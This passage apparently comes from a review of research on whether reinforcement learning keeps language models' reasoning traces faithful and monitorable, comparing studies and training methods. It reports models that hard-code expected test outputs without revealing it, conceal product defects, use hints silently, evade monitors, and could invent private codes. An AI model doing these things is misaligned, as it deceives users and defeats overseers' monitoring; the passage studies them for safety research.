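| Grok-4, ordinary mode | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Average of small models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) | 8% | 55% |

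Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The gap is large, but this explanation depends on how they classified the models. The two DeepSeek models they call "RL-trained" are distilled versions that learned by imitating R1's outputs. They put Grok-4's reasoning mode in the other group based on its behaviour, because its developer had not disclosed how it was trained. Classifying a model by its behaviour makes the link between training and behaviour partly circular.

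A more basic problem with the o4-mini result is that the software may have counted many replies as changed answers because it could not find an answer in them. In another test, the model was given the review and one sentence from its earlier reply, and had to say whether the review was positive or negative. It repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would match it half the time. Shuffling the sentences changed 91% of its answers on the same task. A model given the review should not reverse its answer this often. If the software did miscount, the necessity score would be much too high as well.

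High necessity can also mean that a model is weak. A strong model can redo a missing line of grade-school arithmetic, so deleting the line doesn't change its answer. The small models' average necessity of 55% on GSM8K may only mean that they often couldn't redo the deleted steps. Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity score of 88.7% but got only 43% of the problems right.

A trace can be useful even when its individual sentences have low necessity. Kimi-K2.5 answered 96% of the GSM8K problems correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 2% without, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The model evidently needed to write something, but the sentences left after a deletion were nearly always enough.

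Commercial models also change in too many ways at once for reports on them to isolate the effect of answer-only training. For example, OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased, but the cause is not established.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different properties and compared different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Result for reinforcement learning |
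|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* | The same model before and after | Dependence on the trace, and sufficiency | Mixed, better when the task needed a trace |
| Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju | Checkpoints from the same run | Mainly disclosure of cues | Better early, then flat or worse |
| Han and colleagues | Released versions within a family | Consistency and influence after an inserted flaw | Worse after SFT, almost unchanged without it |
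| Chua and Evans | Reasoning models and ordinary ones | Disclosure of cues | Better |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Models from different developers | Dependence on single sentences | Better, with doubtful labels |

A single improvement could move these measures in opposite directions. If training taught a model to check its work, the model might write that the professor's answer disagrees with its own calculation, which would make the cue easier for a monitor to detect. It would also reject more of RFEval's flawed arguments and recover more easily when someone deletes a sentence, so its scores for causal influence and necessity would fall. A final check that found no mistake would lower its CIR. These three measures would get worse even though readers would probably find the model's traces more useful.

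The effect also depends on the starting model, so a result from one may not carry over to another. The Qwen2.5 models on ReasoningGym had not learned to write long traces, and reinforcement learning often left them with vague ones when they could do the task without writing out steps. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju's models already wrote long traces, so training could build on a habit of discussing the prompt. For MiMo, reinforcement learning lowered the RFEval score when it started from the SFT model but hardly changed it when it started from the base model.

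Whether the task needs a trace probably matters most for how much the answer causally depends on the trace. The direct-answer control and the policy gradient both support this. It is less clear that a model that needs its trace will also use it to disclose what influenced its answer. A model may need pages of calculation to solve a problem and still leave out the hint that led it to choose one method over another.

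The ReasoningGym runs and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju's checkpoints come closest to isolating the effect of answer-only training, because they compare models before and after it while holding the model and its earlier training fixed. They therefore deserve more weight on this question than the comparisons across developers, although all of their models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. RFEval's comparison isolates a stage of reinforcement learning in two model families, but each developer chose the data and settings for that stage.

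Even a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything in the training procedure. The experiments with random rewards showed that clipping and noisy updates can strengthen a model's existing habits without any information about which answers are right. Comparing the trained model with a copy trained on the same questions with random rewards would show how much of a change in the traces comes from rewarding correct answers.

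## What keeps traces faithful during training?

An outcome reward does not depend on whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, so several groups have tried changing training to encourage faithful traces. Some give the model example traces before reinforcement learning, some change the reward or how it updates the model, and some add a training stage afterwards. These methods target different properties, so one can succeed on its own measure and still leave traces unfaithful in another sense.

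### Example traces before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of trace that the model already writes sometimes. Suppose training on a few examples raised the share of rollouts with full working from 0.1% to 30%. Then 94% of groups of eight rollouts would include at least one with full working, and training could then reinforce full working wherever it led to more right answers.

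*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests this idea on eight ReasoningGym tasks, including small sudokus and matrix operations, where ordinary training had left CIR and SR close to zero. OpenAI's o3-mini was instructed to explain each solution as if teaching a student, and its explanations served as example traces. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces, without their final answers, and then ran reinforcement learning with the usual outcome reward. The table shows approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

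| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and ended at roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. Both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning, so the outcome reward seems to have strengthened the written working once the model was used to producing it. On the matrix task, for example, the model now wrote out the matrix after each operation instead of giving a vague plan.

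The examples came from o3-mini, a stronger model, so they taught methods as well as a habit of writing steps. The gain in accuracy may come mostly from the methods. The examples were also written as explanations for a student, so they may not record how o3-mini solved the puzzles. Imitating them makes a trace clearer, but the trace is faithful only if the model uses what it writes.

Whether the benefit carries over to more capable models is also uncertain. In Han and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the RFEval scores of two 7-billion-parameter models, although the test can penalize a model for openly correcting a mistake. Other data may also help, such as the instruction-following data that seemed to make models better at disclosing cues.

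### Rewarding CIR and SR directly

The same researchers also tried adding the two measures to the reward, without any example traces:

reward = outcome + α × SR

reward = outcome + β × CIR

To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points along the trace instead of after every token. Weights of 1 gave the best results. With α at 1, the reward differs greatly from one based only on the answer, because a right answer with a vague trace gets a reward of 1, and so does a wrong answer with a sufficient trace. In a group of four with one of each combination, GRPO would give an advantage of +1.41 to the right answer with a sufficient trace, −1.41 to the wrong answer with a vague trace, and 0 to the other two.

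With the extra reward, both measures rose, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. On tasks the model almost never solved, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

A trace can score well on SR by repeating the question, but the trained models also improved on the stricter SR−, so copying does not explain the whole gain in SR.

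The CIR reward has a different loophole. CIR is higher when the answer becomes likely only late in the trace, so a model could increase its reward by padding the trace before the decisive step or by leaving out a final check. Padding would not help a second model work out the answer, so the rise in SR under the CIR reward suggests that the traces also gained useful content.

### Depending on a trace but not on its content

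A reward for dependence on the trace had no such success in *Why2Speak*, where an assistant decides whether to speak at a given point in a group conversation. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and the reward

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 if the model's decision is right, "dep" is 1 if cutting the model's trace short changes that decision, and both are otherwise 0. A right decision therefore gets a reward of 1.3 if it depends on the full trace and 1 if it doesn't, and a wrong decision gets 0.

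Training hardly changed decision quality. Macro-F1, a score that gives speaking and staying silent equal weight, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with a reward for correct decisions alone and 0.549 with the bonus. The difference between the two rewards was smaller than the variation between runs with the same reward. Results on the faithfulness audits did not improve either, and even the dependence that the bonus targeted did not rise.

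Mendi and Bent's explanation is that a policy can come to depend on a trace being present without depending on its content. Their filler control had shown that much of the measured dependence came from disturbing the format. The bonus rewards this kind of dependence just as it rewards use of the reasoning.

This flaw in the reward is real, but it does not fully explain the result. If the model had learned to exploit the flaw, its raw dependence should have risen. The training was also small, with 150 rounds of 16 prompts, and covered one model and one task. A longer run might have raised the bonus, but for the reason Mendi and Bent give, a higher bonus would not have shown that the model used its reasoning more.

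The same doubt applies to the gains in CIR, because CIR also cuts traces short and the main experiments have no filler control. The gains in SR show that the traces contained more of the information needed to reach an answer, but not that the model used it. Together, the gains make it less likely that a format effect is the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out.

### Checking each step against the evidence

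For questions about a set of documents, a reward can depend on whether the trace uses the right evidence. *FaithRL*, whose rewards for right answers, refusals and wrong answers came up earlier, also adjusts the credit for each step. A verifier checks whether the step relies only on the passages needed for the answer, giving V = 1 if it does and V = 0 if not. The software then multiplies the rollout's advantage A, for every token in that step, by

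M = (1 − α)V + α if A is positive

M = (1 − α)(1 − V) + α if A is zero or negative

Gui and colleagues got the best results with α = 0, which gives unsupported steps no credit in a successful rollout and supported steps no penalty in an unsuccessful one. With α = 1, every step gets the rollout's full advantage, as in GRPO.

The table shows how the two parts of the method affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results, averaged over three sets of questions. Refusing to answer a question that can't be answered from the documents counts as correct.

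| Training | Right | Wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with the step weights | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The step weights alone lowered accuracy by 5 points, but the full method roughly matched GRPO and halved the rate of wrong answers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 84.3%. The share of supported steps in Qwen's traces rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while GRPO did not meaningfully raise it. Checking the steps increased GPU time by 13.7%.

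The model also improved on mathematics it had not trained on. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 14.6 points higher than the GRPO model's, and among correctly answered problems, 68.3% of its steps matched the reference solution, compared with 52.3% for the GRPO model. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to satisfy the verifier on one kind of question.

But the verifier checks which evidence a step uses, not whether the inference is valid, so a step that cites the right passage but misreads it is not penalized when the answer is wrong. The method also needs data that mark the required evidence for every question. Even when the documents support the steps, the model's answer may not have depended on them.

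Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, extended this idea to agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. Their method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the reward:

R = correct answer + 0.05 × use of evidence + 0.02 × support for the answer

The first added term depends on whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved text properly, as judged by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second depends on whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. A third term, which would reward searches that follow from the reasoning, has a weight of zero because existing agents already did well on it.

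The table compares versions of Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter search agent, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Reward | Exact-match accuracy | Evidence used | Answer in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With the evidence term | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| With the support term | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| With both terms | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

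The gain in accuracy is small but fairly stable. Three further runs with the evidence term scored 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. But accuracy can be a poor measure of the quality of the trace. Another version of Search-R1, trained with a reward for format, answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, but it used the evidence only 36.3% of the time, and its last piece of reasoning contained the answer only 15.0% of the time. It often searched again without discussing the text it had just retrieved.

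VERITAS uses the outcome reward alone for the first pass through the data, then phases in the other terms over half a pass. When Zhou and colleagues included the evidence term from the start, the evidence score rose further, to 76.6%, but accuracy fell to 43.3%. Weights above 0.05 also reduced accuracy. They interpret this as the model exploiting the new reward at the expense of exploring different ways to answer.

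The evidence scores have a more basic weakness: the same judge model was used both to provide the reward and to measure the improvement. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from traces written before the new training. If the policy learned to write traces that the judge wrongly scores highly, the score would rise without any improvement in the reasoning. The support term is even easier to satisfy, because a model can state a remembered answer in its reasoning just before giving it.

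### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

Jia, Benton and Easley kept the outcome reward but changed how it updates the model, so that information from the prompt would reach the answer through the trace. They tried four methods with GRPO.

The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt when the software computes the update. If z(i, j) is the attention score that determines how much token i draws on token j, the method sets

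z(i, j) = −∞ for every answer token i and prompt token j

The model still sees the prompt when it writes rollouts, but the update can no longer reinforce ways of getting the answer directly from the prompt.

The gradient mask leaves the attention scores unchanged and blocks only the gradients through them:

z(i, j) → sg( z(i, j) ) for the same pairs of tokens

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means that the software treats a quantity as a constant when it differentiates.

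The third method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions of trace tokens contribute directly to changes in the parameters. For a layer with inputs X, weights W and bias b, it computes

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

where m is 1 at trace positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The output Y is the same as usual. The reward for the answer still has an effect, but mainly by changing how the model writes and represents the trace that the answer tokens draw on.

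The fourth method, FACT, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt by

δ = ε × sign( ∇L )

where L is the loss of the update and ε sets the size of the disturbance. It then computes the update with the disturbed prompt, so that relying directly on the prompt becomes less dependable.

The first test used arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, so Gemma 3 1B could get about that share of answers right by copying it. During ordinary GRPO training, the model copied the guess increasingly often but seldom mentioned it in its traces. All four methods made the traces mention the guess much more often. Overall accuracy stayed near 75% with most of them, but CoT Gradient was substantially more accurate than ordinary GRPO when the guess was wrong.

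Mentioning the guess more often doesn't show that the answer depends on the mention. Jia, Benton and Easley tested this by changing the value of the guess, first in the prompt and then in the trace, and measuring how far each change shifted the answer distribution. Writing K(trace) and K(prompt) for the two KL divergences, the score is

( K(trace) − K(prompt) ) / ( K(trace) + K(prompt) )

If changing the trace gives a divergence of 0.6 and changing the prompt gives 0.2, the score is +0.5, which means the trace has more influence. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks, while FACT improved it less consistently. This test controls for the problem in *Why2Speak* because it changes the trace's content without removing the trace.

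The second experiment rewarded Gemma 3 4B for repairing programs so that they passed a set of visible tests. With every method, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. Under ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed the table, and the gradient mask did not help. The other three methods made the traces reveal it much more often, so the cheating was easier to notice.

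In the third test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on ordinary mathematics problems. CoT Gradient matched GRPO's accuracy, and when the researchers later inserted wrong hints, both models followed them about equally often. But even though it had seen no hints in training, the CoT Gradient model included the hint in its trace for about 90% of the answers that followed one, while the GRPO model did so less and less as training went on.

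The masks become impractical for long texts because their memory use grows with the square of the text's length. CoT Gradient avoids this problem and had the most consistent results, but the largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters.

### Making the trace predict the output

Researchers can also try to repair degraded traces through further training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a stage that maximizes the mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt. This quantity measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. The stage does not use correct answers, labels or a monitor.

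The software samples n traces and outputs for the same prompt. It then compares how probable each output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces in the group:

r(i) = (1/length of y(i)) × [ log π(y(i) | x, z(i)) − log( (1/n) Σ π(y(i) | x, z(k)) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, z(i) is a trace, y(i) is the output that followed it, and the sum runs over all n traces z(k). Suppose there are four traces, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or 1.07. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

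A trace therefore gets no reward just for being present, a control that the bonus in *Why2Speak* lacked. But a necessary trace can also get no reward if every rollout contains a different valid derivation of the same answer, because all the traces then make that answer equally likely. The reward also favours a trace that contains a word-for-word draft of the output, whether or not the draft explains anything.

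The software also caps the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so most of the improvement has to come from the least informative traces. In addition, it limits how far the probabilities of outputs after a given trace can move from those of the starting model, as measured by χ² divergence. Without this limit, the model could raise the mutual information by inventing a private code in which an innocuous phrase stands for a particular output.

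Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of degraded model. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to shorten its traces. A judge model rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how readable each trace was and how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. On difficult science questions, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new stage recovered less than 0.2 points, or 56% of the loss, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a set of general questions and 24% on AIME, and accuracy on both stayed the same or improved.

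The other two models had learned to hide unwanted behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. A customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B was trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and warned of monitoring. The table shows how often each model misbehaved and what share of that misbehaviour the monitor detected.

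| Model | Misbehaviour before | After | Detected before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Denials of a product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

These are large improvements, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining faulty programs. The share of fully correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, even though the reward didn't depend on correctness. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the old and new programming models. Most of the gain came from the new traces, which the old model could already turn into correct code. This is good evidence that the traces' content affected the output. It also means that the training partly changed the model's behaviour, rather than only revealing what the old model had been doing.

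The limit on output probabilities mattered for the programming model. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the faulty programs but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others, compared with 3.9% with the limit. Only 20.7% of the programs were fully correct without the limit.

The evidence is weaker for models whose traces had not degraded. After a 7-billion-parameter model received the same training on safety questions, a small monitor could better predict from a partial trace whether the model's response would be unsafe. The monitor's balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one benchmark and by three to five points on two others. But for GPT-OSS-120B, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error, while the average trace grew from 71 to 115 sentences.

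### Leaving the trace ungraded

OpenAI aims to keep the automated graders used in reinforcement learning from scoring traces, so that the reward does not depend directly on them. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that reading traces has been an effective way to detect misaligned behaviour, but that enough pressure on the traces would probably make it less effective. Rewarding a model for how its traces look can teach it to write acceptable traces while continuing to misbehave.

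OpenAI has not always followed this policy. During the training of some recent models, graders accidentally saw traces. OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. These incidents suggest that limited grading need not ruin a model's traces, but they don't show how much grading would be safe. OpenAI has also released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, which other developers can use to measure changes in monitorability without rewarding them.

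The policy conflicts most directly with the SR reward, FaithRL and VERITAS, in which another model judges the trace and its verdict affects the update. The CIR and mutual-information rewards use no outside reader, so they do not train the model against a particular monitor, but they still put optimization pressure on the trace. Example traces are easier to reconcile with the policy because the model learns from them before reinforcement learning begins. The methods of Jia, Benton and Easley also fit the policy because they leave the reward unchanged.

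Leaving the trace ungraded removes one cause of unfaithfulness but does not make the trace faithful. Traces were ungraded in both the ReasoningGym experiments, where some became vague, and the arithmetic experiment, where the model learned to use the professor's guess without mentioning it. Anwar and colleagues also cite work in which rewards based only on outputs led to less revealing traces on new tasks.

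Whether to avoid rewarding the trace therefore depends on what could go wrong. For a small model solving puzzles, the main danger is an empty trace, and rewarding sufficient working seems a reasonable compromise to avoid it. For an agent that could earn reward by cheating, a readable trace may be one of the few ways to detect the cheating, so it makes sense to try example traces or a change to the update before rewarding the trace. A developer who does reward the trace needs a separate monitor that played no part in training, because the score from the model that supplied the reward is no longer independent evidence.
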